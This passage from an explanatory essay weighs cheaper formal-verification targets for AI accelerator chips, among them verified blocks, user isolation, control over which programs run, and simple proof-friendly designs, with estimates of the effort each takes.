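Optimists and sceptics disagree less about chip designs than about AI safety as a whole. The optimists already have good evidence for arithmetic units, because the intended result is a formula and AI can do most of the remaining work. The sceptics are right that, for the memory system and schedulers, people must first decide what the hardware should guarantee.

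### Cheaper targets

A company that can't afford a complete proof could aim for less.

| Target | What the proof would guarantee | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Selected blocks | Each block meets its specification when its neighbours respect its constraints | Whether they do, and whether the blocks work together |
| Isolation between users | One user's programs can't affect or read another's data | Whether anyone's results are correct |
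| Control over what runs | No program runs until a checking circuit has accepted it | Whether accepted programs run correctly |
| A regular accelerator designed for proof | Every valid sequence of commands gives the specified result | Results on other, more flexible chips |

Companies already prove selected blocks correct. Google's engineers considered it impractical to verify a complete encryption unit, so they separately verified the two parts that do the calculations. For an accelerator, the obvious choices are the tensor cores, where a proof takes weeks, and the blocks where a bug would stop the whole chip.

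Isolation matters to customers who share a chip. A proof could compare two copies of the accelerator in which user A does the same thing and user B does something different:

same inputs from A ⇒ same outputs to A, whatever B does

The specification is short and doesn't mention rounding. In the proof, engineers could replace each multiplier with an unknown function, since a multiplier that is always wrong in the same way doesn't reveal B's data. But the proof would still have to cover everything the users share, including the caches, the network and the HBM controllers.

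The result would also depend on whether "same outputs" includes when they arrive. If it does, an ordinary shared memory controller fails, because B's requests can delay A's, and A can learn something from the delay. Designers could give each user fixed time slots, as one of the proved DRAM controllers does, but in simulation that controller reached only about 13 percent of the speed of a common high-performance policy.

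To guarantee control over what runs on Tegmark and Omohundro's GPU, engineers would have to prove that every route by which instructions can reach a core passes through the checking circuit, and that nothing can change a program after the check. This proof would cover far less logic than a proof that all the GPU's results are correct, but one forgotten route, such as a debugging port, would defeat the guarantee. It would also be only as good as the rule the circuit enforces.

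The fourth target is to simplify the chip and leave the theorem unchanged. A designer could build a grid of identical multiply-and-add elements, fix the schedule in advance and leave out caches. *TensorLift* shows that one proof about an element covers grids of any size. If the whole chip had only ten distinct blocks, verifying it would take 10 to 400 person-years by the formula above, before any saving from AI.

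Such a chip would suit fixed-size matrix multiplication, but it would be slower or harder to program for work with irregular memory accesses. It could still be worth building for customers who need strong guarantees more than the highest speed.
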